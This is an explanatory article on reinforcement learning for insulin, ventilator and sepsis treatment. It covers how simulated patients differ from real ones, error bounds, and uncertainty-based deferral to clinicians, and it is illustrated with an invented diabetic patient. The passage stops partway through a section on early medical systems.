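# Uncertainty-aware deferral in medical reinforcement learning when the simulator-reality gap is large

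## How medical reinforcement learning works and what deferral adds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Medical researchers have applied it to treatments that clinicians adjust repeatedly as a patient changes, such as insulin in diabetes, ventilator settings, and fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A program cannot safely learn by trying doses on sick people, so most of these systems learn from simulated patients or hospital records. Deferral is a safeguard for when a real patient responds differently from the simulated or recorded ones. The system leaves the treatment decision at that step to a clinician.

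### One insulin decision

Ruth, an invented patient, has type 1 diabetes, so her body makes almost no insulin. She is in hospital after a knee operation and wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. The pump supplies a steady background flow of insulin, called the basal dose, and larger doses at meals. At 13:00 Ruth ate a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate and took 6 units of insulin for it. It is now 15:00, her glucose is 150 mg/dL, and the system has to set the basal dose for the next hour.

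Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the *state* is the description of the patient used to make the decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) builds the state from the current glucose reading, eight earlier readings at half-hour intervals, and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body. In these estimates, the active amount from each dose or meal falls linearly to zero over four hours, so half of Ruth's lunchtime insulin still counts at 15:00. A basal flow of 1 unit an hour adds about 2 units, for a total of roughly 5 units of active insulin alongside 30 grams of active carbohydrate.

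The *action* is the basal dose. The *transition* is the move to the next state, whose probability depends only on the present state and the action. The state therefore has to include some history, because a reading of 150 means something different when a patient's glucose is steady than when it has been dropping for an hour. Even with that history, the sensor is noisy, so Emerson and colleagues treat Ruth's kind of problem as a partially observable process, in which the system has only an imperfect view of the true state.

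The *reward* scores each result. Emerson and colleagues use the negative of a clinical risk score for a glucose level $g$:

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10 \cdot \left(3.5506 \cdot \left(\log(g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right)^2$$

The score is zero near 139 mg/dL. It comes to about 3.5 at 180 and about 25 at 70, although both are edges of the same target range, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, in every state. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from there onward under a given policy:

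$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms use a related quantity, the Q-value, the expected total discounted reward from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy.

Suppose the system can either keep Ruth's basal flow at 1 unit an hour or stop it for an hour, and suppose for simplicity that only her glucose at 17:00 counts. If she responds as usual, she will be at 130 with the flow on and 160 with it off. If she turns out to be unusually sensitive to insulin this afternoon, she will be at 70 or 95. The risk score then gives these expected rewards:

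| Predicted chance that Ruth is unusually sensitive | Keep the flow on | Stop it for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 20% | −5.2 | −2.3 |

The better action changes when the predicted chance passes about 4.4%. Ruth's sensor readings are the same in both rows, and only the transition probability differs. That probability comes from a simulator, which here means any model that predicts a patient's next state from the current state and treatment. If the simulator puts the chance at 2% and the truth is 20%, the policy will continue the insulin, which is optimal in the simulator but wrong for Ruth. The simulator-reality gap is this difference between the simulated and real patient's response, together with the loss of performance it causes.

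### Three ways to train a policy

Some simulators use equations to model physiology. The best known in diabetes, UVA/Padova, models how glucose and insulin move through the body. According to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. It came with models of sensor and pump error and 300 virtual people, whose parameters the developers drew from distributions describing the type 1 population. A version with parameters fitted to Ruth alone would be her digital twin.

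Simulation is attractive because it provides experience quickly. According to the 2012 review *Diabetes Technology*, a day of automated glucose control takes under two seconds to simulate, and learning by trial and error takes many days. Emerson and colleagues cite one project that needed 1,530 simulated days to develop personalised dosing policies and another that needed 7,000, which is more than 19 years. Simulation can rule out bad controllers and test extreme situations, but *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

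A simulator can also be built from patient records. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a "patient model" on data from 12,981 hospital patients and 119,941 days of treatment. The model uses a patient's history and a proposed insulin dose to predict the next glucose values at seven points in the day. They then trained the policy on this model, and also trained it to imitate clinicians' prescriptions so that its doses stayed within a reasonable range. The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L for patients from the development hospitals and 2.28 mmol/L for patients from elsewhere, or roughly 40 mg/dL. If the model predicted 110 mg/dL for Ruth, an error of that size could mean her glucose was actually at the lower edge of the range.

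Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from recorded treatment, so it doesn't try actions on patients and can work without a simulator. The algorithm estimates Q-values from recorded steps (state, dose, reward, next state). Its typical failure is to overestimate the value of doses that clinicians rarely or never gave in a state, because the records contain little or nothing to correct those estimates. A policy that picks the highest Q-value will then tend to choose those doses. Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods that Emerson and colleagues tested, counters this by lowering the estimates for doses absent from the data. In their experiments, offline learning raised time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, from 61.6% with the strongest baseline to 65.3%. The records came from the UVA/Padova simulator, however, so the study tested the learning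 method but not whether its gains carry over to real patients.

VentPilot, a system for ventilator settings published in October 2026, learned from real records. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations spent more days off the ventilator, 5.0 more in one group and 3.1 more in another. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that these figures are associations, because nobody assigned the patients to care guided by VentPilot.

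The training route also affects deferral. A system with a simulator predicts the next reading, and its developers can compare that prediction with the actual reading half an hour later. A system that has only learned Q-values makes no such prediction, so its developers have to add a separate predictor if they want that check.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis became a standard test case for the field, and much of the later work on it starts from the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described this system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They built it to suggest doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and divided each patient's course into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the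 onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped the measurements, which covered 48 variables including vital signs and laboratory results, into 750 patient states. Five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor gave 25 actions. At the end of a patient's course, the system received a reward of 100 if the patient had survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

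The simulator in this design is a table of transition probabilities, which Komorowski and colleagues estimated by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. They then solved the decision process by policy iteration, which starts from a random policy and alternates between computing its value and improving it until nothing changes. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians had given reasonably often.

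Even so, the training data are sparse. The training set was 80% of the admissions, or 13,666 patients, with at most 18 steps each. That gives at most about 246,000 transitions for 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of no more than about 13 each. Clinicians treat most patients in a few familiar ways, so many combinations must have had far fewer.

On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the estimated value of the AI policy was 84.5 on the scale from −100 to 100, against 56.9 for the clinicians. These are off-policy estimates, which means they were calculated from data collected under a different policy, and no patient received the AI Clinician's doses. Shengpu Tang and colleagues also found that the large majority of papers using reinforcement learning to analyse sepsis treatment over the past decade, including their own, had slightly misaligned the data in time, so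 that a later event could help to "predict" an earlier one. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that systems with this flaw would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states, and that test data with the same misalignment would hide the problem.

The AI Clinician assigns each new patient to the closest of its 750 states, however distant, and its policy has a dose for every state. This matters for deferral because a patient who is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, still gets a recommendation that looks the same as any other.

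### Handing over, and withholding advice

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, add deferral to the system's list of possible actions. When the system defers, the clinician's own policy decides the treatment for that step, and the system chooses again at the next step whether to defer. This treats the clinician as another policy with a value, so deferring helps only when the clinician would do better than the system by enough to justify the interruption. Joshi and colleagues note that deferring too late can allow irreversible harm, while deferring too early burdens the staff.

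A handover involves different steps depending on whether the system acts or advises. An acting system controls the treatment until it defers. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials of systems ranging from tools that only advise to pumps that dose by themselves. One of the self-dosing systems, AIDANET, uses a small neural network to set insulin doses and could run without the wearer announcing meals; six adults used it for a week. Its network imitates an older control algorithm and was not trained by reinforcement learning, but it controls treatment as an acting reinforcement learning system would. When such a system defers, someone has to take over, and the pump needs a safe default until they do.

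An advising system leaves the decision to the clinician and defers by withholding its advice. The AI Clinician and the insulin system of Wang and colleagues both work this way. Deferral is a smaller change here than in a system that acts on its own, since the clinician was going to decide anyway. In practice, though, an advising system can come close to making the decisions itself. In a 16-patient trial of Wang and colleagues' system, doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of another advisory insulin tool in 149 hospital patients, in which doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Glucose control was no worse than under senior physicians, so the doctors may have agreed because the doses were good. Still, their review was the only protection against a bad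 dose, and they almost always accepted the tool's recommendation.

The two kinds also make decisions at different frequencies, which makes their deferral rates (the share of decisions handed to clinicians) hard to compare. A pump that decides every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, so a deferral rate of 1% means about five handovers a day for a single patient. The AI Clinician makes six decisions a day, so the same rate means one withheld recommendation about every 17 days. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that systems should need stronger evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are, and asks researchers to state plainly whether a system advises or acts.

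### Two kinds of uncertainty

Zhao also complains that many studies measure uncertainty without specifying what it should be used for. That depends partly on the kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. It is high for Ruth if the training data contain few patients who have just had surgery. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the model is right. If Ruth ate the same lunch with the same insulin on ten identical days, her glucose at 17:00 would still differ from day to day.

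Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, explained how clinicians should interpret aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. High aleatoric with low epistemic uncertainty means the patient's course is hard to predict and the patient needs close monitoring. High epistemic uncertainty means the recommendation itself is unreliable, which makes it the natural trigger for a handover. They estimated both for a version of the AI Clinician's decision process, and epistemic uncertainty was highest in the states that patients rarely visited, as expected.

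That result also exposes a difficulty, which is that a simulator can be wrong about a state even when it has plenty of its own data there. Ruth's state at 15:00, two hours after lunch with a glucose of 150, is very ordinary. A simulator can generate it thousands of times, so an uncertainty estimate that tracks how often a state occurs will be low. But a physiotherapist is about to take Ruth for a long walk on her new knee. Exercise strengthens insulin's effect, and Emerson and colleagues note that almost no glucose simulator includes exercise, so the simulator is wrong about Ruth despite the low uncertainty estimate.

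### From mismatch to rescue

Suppose the walk starts at 15:05. At 15:30 the simulator predicts a glucose of 145 mg/dL, but the sensor shows 118, falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. The mismatch began with the exercise, and this gap of 27 mg/dL is the first visible sign of it. The system needs a rule for when such a gap should trigger a handover. With a threshold of 20 mg/dL it defers at once, while a threshold of 40 makes it wait but might also spare the nurses a dozen false alarms that week.

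At the present rate, Ruth's blood sugar will reach 70 in 24 minutes. Stopping the pump will do little in that time, because about 4 units of insulin are already active in her body and can't be removed. She needs sugar, so a nurse has to get the message, understand it, reach the physiotherapy room and give her juice before 15:54. If the system takes another 15 minutes to confirm the signal, the nurse will have nine minutes to do this.

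## How simulated patients differ from real ones

The simulator missed Ruth's falling glucose because it has no equations for exercise. Other gaps have different causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Fitting the simulator to Ruth's readings, for example, would close some gaps but only hide others.

### Two ways to build a simulated patient

Researchers call a simulator built from physiological equations, like UVA/Padova, mechanistic. Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, used a compact one for intensive-care patients. Its central equation gives the rate at which blood glucose $G$ changes:

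$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -p_G\,G - S_I\,G\,\frac{Q}{1+\alpha_G Q} + \frac{P + EGP - CNS}{V}$$

The first term is glucose that the body clears without insulin. The second is the effect of $Q$, the insulin now acting in the tissues. The last adds glucose from food ($P$) and from the body's own production ($EGP$), subtracts what the brain consumes ($CNS$), and divides by the volume in which glucose spreads. Insulin sensitivity, $S_I$, is how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers glucose. Chase and colleagues estimate $S_I$ separately for each hour of a patient's record. They set the other parameters to population values, because a few glucose readings aren't enough to estimate them all.

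The patient model of Wang and colleagues is a learned simulator. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses another, built from neural networks trained on intensive-care data for sepsis and ventilation. The networks compress a patient's measurements, and the time since each one, into a numerical state, then predict the next state from the current state and the treatment. The policy trains first on real patient histories extended by predicted steps, and later on entirely predicted ones.

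A learned simulator doesn't need anyone to write down the physiology, but it may not learn how treatment affects glucose. Glucose changes slowly, so a network can forecast well by roughly repeating the last few readings. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* warns that such a network may track glucose closely and still respond wrongly when someone changes the insulin or carbohydrate. It might forecast nearly the same glucose for Ruth with 5 units of insulin as with none, and a policy trained on it would treat insulin as almost harmless. A learned simulator also inherits the flaws of its records, including timing errors and hidden confounding (unrecorded factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome).

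### Where the gap comes from

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, put the loss of performance for a policy $\pi$ into a formula, with the same measure $\psi$ in the simulator and in reality:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The gap between simulated and real patients has been traced to mismatches in transitions, observations, actions and rewards. In medicine, the transitions can be wrong because a parameter has the wrong value, a mechanism is missing, or the patients come from a different population.

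Insulin sensitivity is the standard example of a wrong parameter. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016), in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects*, fitted the UVA/Padova simulator to real patients and found that sensitivity varied in each person with no specific pattern. Sensitivity was also around 30% below the simulator's nominal values in the 47 people studied, according to Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. With that gap, a dose that lowers the simulated patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL would lower the real patient's by only about 35 mg/dL.

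Many simulators don't model stress. In severe illness, stress hormones make the body produce more glucose and respond less to insulin, and an operation like Ruth's can do the same to a lesser degree. Unannounced meals create a similar problem, because even good equations for digestion don't help if nobody enters the meal. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/Padova also did not account for the time of day, and produced identical glucose curves for the same meal at breakfast, lunch or dinner. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) describes the upgrade that added daily changes in insulin sensitivity.

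A simulated population can differ from the real one because of how researchers select patient records. Chase and colleagues started with 350 patients from a Belgian trial and kept 211. They dropped patients who received no insulin, had fewer than five glucose measurements, or had little or no recorded carbohydrate for more than 48 hours. Of the 139 they removed, 106 came from the group with the more relaxed glucose target. The virtual patients therefore over-represent people whom staff treated and measured intensively.

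Measurement error can hide an emergency. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated a nine-year-old girl whose glucose sensor showed about 94 mg/dL when a fingerstick meter showed 50. An open-source controller that relied on the sensor left her below 70 for 11% of a three-day test, compared with 3.5% for an AI agent that checked the meter. Sensor readings can also lag behind blood glucose. If Ruth's sensor runs ten minutes behind while her glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a reading of 118 means that she is already at 98, and the nurse has 14 minutes left instead of 24.

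Staff and equipment don't always deliver treatment as ordered. In the Belgian trial, nurses in the intensive group took only 52% of the glucose measurements the protocol required in simulation. Each measurement could change the dose, so the missed ones changed the treatment. The median patient received 1.4 units of insulin an hour, while the simulated protocol gave 2.5. *Risk and reward*, a study of longer intervals between glucose checks, notes that virtual trials assume full compliance and leave out factors that might influence a nurse's decisions, such as a low reading.

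A policy can be trained on the wrong reward even if all the simulator's predictions are correct. Early trials of tight glucose control in intensive care, with a target of about 110 mg/dL, cut deaths by up to 45%, but Chase and colleagues acknowledge that some later trials found no benefit. A policy rewarded for reaching that target could therefore reach it every time, both in the simulator and at the bedside, without helping the patient. Comparing predicted with measured glucose would not reveal this problem. Xu and colleagues partly guard against it by rewarding survival as well as improvements in organ function and lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, but the balance between these rewards still depends on weights that clinicians chose.

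### What fitting can and cannot fix

Suppose the simulator has the right equations but uses an average patient's insulin sensitivity. A few days of Ruth's readings would be enough to estimate her own sensitivity, which her digital twin could use instead. The twin should then stay accurate when her treatment changes, because the fitted value describes a real property of her body.

When a simulator lacks a mechanism that is affecting a patient, no values of its parameters describe that patient correctly. In one case simulated by Li and colleagues, an infusion set leaked and only 15% of the pump's insulin reached the patient. The glucose readings look much like those of a patient whose insulin sensitivity has dropped to 15% of normal, and a simulator without leaks has to explain them that way. It may fit the readings very well and forecast accurately while the leak lasts. But once a nurse replaces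 the set, each unit the pump delivers is nearly seven times as strong as the simulator predicts. Li and colleagues' AI agent confused the causes in a similar way. It attributed the readings to unreported food or changing insulin needs, and replaced the set only after almost 13 hours. When the leak returned, it kept adding insulin and never replaced the set again.

Exercise has a comparable effect. Resalat and colleagues' simulator models it by raising the patient's insulin sensitivity during activity. In their equations, a sustained treadmill run at 60% of maximum oxygen use multiplies two of the three sensitivity values by almost five, so no single value can describe the same person at rest and on the treadmill. Chase and colleagues refit their model every hour, which captures such a change only after it has happened. Their model matched past readings to within 0.25% at the median, but a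 parameter that can change every hour could match almost any slowly changing glucose curve.

A simulator's good fit under the old treatment is therefore weak evidence that it will fit under a new one. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* similarly notes that a small sensor bias may look acceptable under past policies but still lead to unsafe control under a different one.

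### How small errors add up

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Medical world models* that long simulated courses can become unreliable because errors compound. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value.

Fix a policy. Let $P(s'|s)$ be the real patient's probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat P(s'|s)$ the simulator's. The *total variation* between them is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the simulator gave Ruth a 2% chance of being unusually sensitive and the truth was 20%, it was 0.18. Assume that it is at most $e$ in every state, that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that the simulator has the rewards right. The real and simulated values are then

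$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\left[V(s') - \hat V(s')\right] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\right]\hat V(s')$$

The first sum is error carried back from later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, this part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. The second sum is the error made at this step. Values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $e$ of the probability from the worst state to the best changes the expected value by at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

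$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma e R}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $e = 0.02$ and $R = 1$, the error is at most 1.8, and the largest possible value is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative because it rises to 198 and no value can exceed 100.

The bound becomes useless because the derivation lets the simulator misplace a fresh 2% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least $(1-e)^t$ of the probability remains shared after $t$ steps, which leads to

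$$\Delta \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

This gives 1.53 out of 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 66 out of 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. For example, the simulated patient could stay well forever, while the real patient has a 2% chance at each step of a permanent decline that earns no further reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulator would estimate the value at 100 when it is 34.

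A policy trained to be optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the trained policy's value and underestimate the best real policy's value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is again more than the maximum.

For Ruth's hourly decisions, a discount factor of 0.9 puts most of the weight on the next ten hours, and a factor of 0.99 puts it on the next hundred. Simulator errors can build up over those hours, so a simulator accurate enough to plan an afternoon may be useless for planning a hospital stay. Over the AI Clinician's 18 steps, an error of 2% per step could make its simulator's predicted chance of survival wrong by as much as 30 percentage points.

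These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also writes the value error as a sum along the path the real patient follows, so mistakes about states the patient never reaches don't add to it. But the assumption about $e$ is hard to meet. If the simulator's forecast for 15:30 is tightly centred on 145 and Ruth's possible readings are centred on 118, the two distributions barely overlap and the total variation is close to 1, so one missing mechanism can break the 2% limit in a single step.

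### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms perform when only the patient changes. These algorithms maximise reward while keeping an expected penalty, such as one for dangerous glucose levels, under a limit. The simulator, which extends the UVA/Padova family of equations, covers type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 with and without one, in children, adolescents and adults. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient didn't always follow the advice.

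For each of these nine cohorts, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient in one-day episodes. They then tested the policies on nine other patients over seven simulated days, without further training. The new patients differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity and absorption, which the policies could not observe. The risk index below is similar to the risk score in Ruth's example, and lower values are better.

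| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
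| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues set targets of time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the unseen patients. PCPO improved slightly on the unseen patients, but it had never learned to control glucose. A shield, which checks the policy's actions at run time, recovered some of the loss for most algorithms.

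The training patient and the nine others in this test are all simulated with the same family of equations, so they share the same mechanisms. The loss of 8 to 13 points therefore measures differences between patients, not the full gap between simulation and reality. Kwon and colleagues also made the extreme choice of training on a single patient, to mimic scarce data. A policy trained on many varied patients would probably lose less.

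The table still gives a reason to distrust results from the simulator that trained the policy. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that recommends insulin and meals, reached 85.5% time in range in a simulator learned from real patients' data, but it was trained in the same simulator, so the figure is comparable to the table's first column. The problem also occurs outside diabetes. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) added noise, varying drug responses and missing data to simulated cancer, sepsis and glucose treatment, and found that common algorithms performed inconsistently.

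### Comparisons with real patients

Researchers have compared the UVA/Padova simulator with real data several times, and its recurring weakness has been low glucose. In *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report that patients in trials of automated insulin delivery had low glucose much more often than the 2008 version's virtual patients. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2013 version, which changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Resalat and colleagues note that this version instead significantly overestimated the time spent with low glucose.

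Resalat and colleagues matched 20 virtual patients from their own simulator to 20 real ones by weight and daily insulin, and gave both groups the same meals and the same control algorithm. The virtual patients spent 78.1% of the time in range and the real ones 74.3%, a gap of 3.8 points by Da and colleagues' definition. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 pairs this doesn't show that the two groups are equivalent. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* tested for equivalence directly by reproducing a clinical trial in simulation. Time in range passed the equivalence test, at 84.9% simulated and 84.3% observed in one of the trial's two modes, but time below range did not.

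A simulator can match these group averages and still be wrong about an individual patient such as Ruth. To predict the effects of a new policy, a virtual patient fitted under one treatment must respond correctly to another, and Chase and colleagues came closer to testing this. The Belgian trial had randomly assigned patients to a glucose target of about 80–110 or 140–180 mg/dL. Chase and colleagues fitted virtual patients to each group, then simulated the other group's protocol on them. For the lower target, median glucose was 117 mg/dL in simulation and 112 in real patients. For the higher target, it was 153 in simulation and 146 in real patients.

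The agreement is impressive, but it arises partly because both protocols keep adjusting insulin until glucose nears the target. A simulator with the wrong insulin response could therefore reach roughly the right glucose with the wrong dose. The doses did differ, with the simulated low-target protocol using 4.5 units an hour, about three times what the real patients received. Chase and colleagues attribute most of this difference to food, since the virtual patients came from a group that received 2.6 times as much carbohydrate, and some to more frequent measurement. That explanation is plausible, but these differences mean the test supports the simulator's predictions of glucose levels more firmly than its predictions of how glucose responds to a dose.

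Such tests remain rare. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a scoping review, counted 21 studies that used accuracy measures and statistical tests, but only four that used clinical trials.

Chase and colleagues also checked individual forecasts. The median error one hour ahead was 3.5%, well below the 7–12% error of the glucose measurements, but errors were larger at two to four hours. At least 80% of the hourly forecasts were within 10%. A system that defers has to recognise the patients whose forecasts are off by more than that.

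## Uncertainty estimates learned inside the simulator

The most convenient approach would be for the system to estimate how uncertain its own models' predictions are and defer whenever the epistemic part is high. Several methods produce such estimates. They are good at finding patients who are missing from the training data, but much less useful when that data came from an inaccurate simulator.

### Splitting the variance

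The *return* is the total discounted reward from one course of treatment, and the value is its average. Suppose two equally likely models predict Ruth's return. One gives a mean of 8 and the other a mean of 6, and each gives a variance of 4 around its own mean. The law of total variance divides the overall variance of the return $Z$ into two parts, with $\theta$ standing for the choice of model:

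$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances within each model, (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The epistemic part is the variance of the two means, which is 1 because each mean lies 1 away from their average of 7. The total is 5. More data should bring the two means closer together, which would shrink the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part unchanged.

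### How each method works

To use this formula, developers need a set of plausible models. An ensemble provides one by brute force. The developers train several networks, often five, on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and usually learns from its own bootstrap sample, which is a random draw from the training data that includes some records twice and omits others. For networks that predict the next state, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, define disagreement as the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean prediction:

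$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat{s}'_m - \bar{s}' \right\rVert^2$$

If five networks predict Ruth's 15:30 glucose as 140, 143, 145, 147 and 150 mg/dL, the mean is 145 mg/dL and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 11.6 (a standard deviation of 3.4 mg/dL). *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same calculation to networks that predict Q-values. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reasoning behind both versions, which is that the networks converge on the same prediction where they have data and differ where they don't.

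An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one network. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a median training time of 17.5 seconds for an ensemble and 3.8 seconds for a single network. The extra time is trivial for networks of this size, but some methods need many more members. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) notes that ensembles of Q-networks often have to be large to give reliable estimates, and that they tend to mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

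Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this random switching during prediction, when all the units would normally be on, and runs the same patient's data through the network perhaps 50 times. It then treats the 50 outputs as the predictions of 50 different models. Training takes no more computation than usual, and there is ample time for 50 passes when a decision comes once an hour. The weakness is that all 50 versions share one set of weights, and the spread of their outputs depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developers choose.

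A Bayesian posterior over transitions starts from the records themselves. Take one state and one treatment in a table like the AI Clinician's, and suppose for simplicity that a patient can only stay stable or get worse. If every probability of getting worse is equally plausible beforehand, and $k$ of $n$ recorded patients got worse, the posterior is a Beta distribution with

$$\text{mean } p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n+3}$$

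With 3 out of 13 patients, the estimate is 27% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With 300 out of 1,300, it is 23% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. When there are more than two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta.

To estimate the epistemic uncertainty in a policy's value, a program repeatedly draws a complete transition table from the posterior and calculates the policy's value under it. The variance of these values is the epistemic uncertainty, and a handover rule can also use the draws directly. A hundred draws require solving the decision process a hundred times, which is practical for 750 states. Computing an exact posterior is infeasible for a large neural network, so dropout and ensembles serve as approximations.

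Distributional reinforcement learning trains the network to predict the whole distribution of returns, whereas standard methods learn only the mean. A treatment that always gives a return of 8 has the same mean as one that gives 0 or 16 with equal probability, so standard methods can't tell them apart. The network represents the distribution either as probabilities for a fixed list of returns (51 in a common version) or as quantiles, the values below which given shares of the returns fall. Its output layer grows, but the rest of the network can stay the same.

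The spread that one such network learns is aleatoric, so developers still need several networks or a posterior over the weights to get an epistemic estimate. The spread also reflects whatever produced the training data. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, trained their sepsis policy in a simulator that generates new patient histories from transition probabilities in hospital records. In their work, a wide distribution means that simulated patients given the same treatment had very different outcomes.

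### Two early medical systems

Festor and colleagues, whose advice on reading the two kinds of uncertainty appeared earlier, combined quantiles with a Bayesian treatment of the network's weights. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th quantile of the return under weights $\theta$. Festor and colleagues estimate

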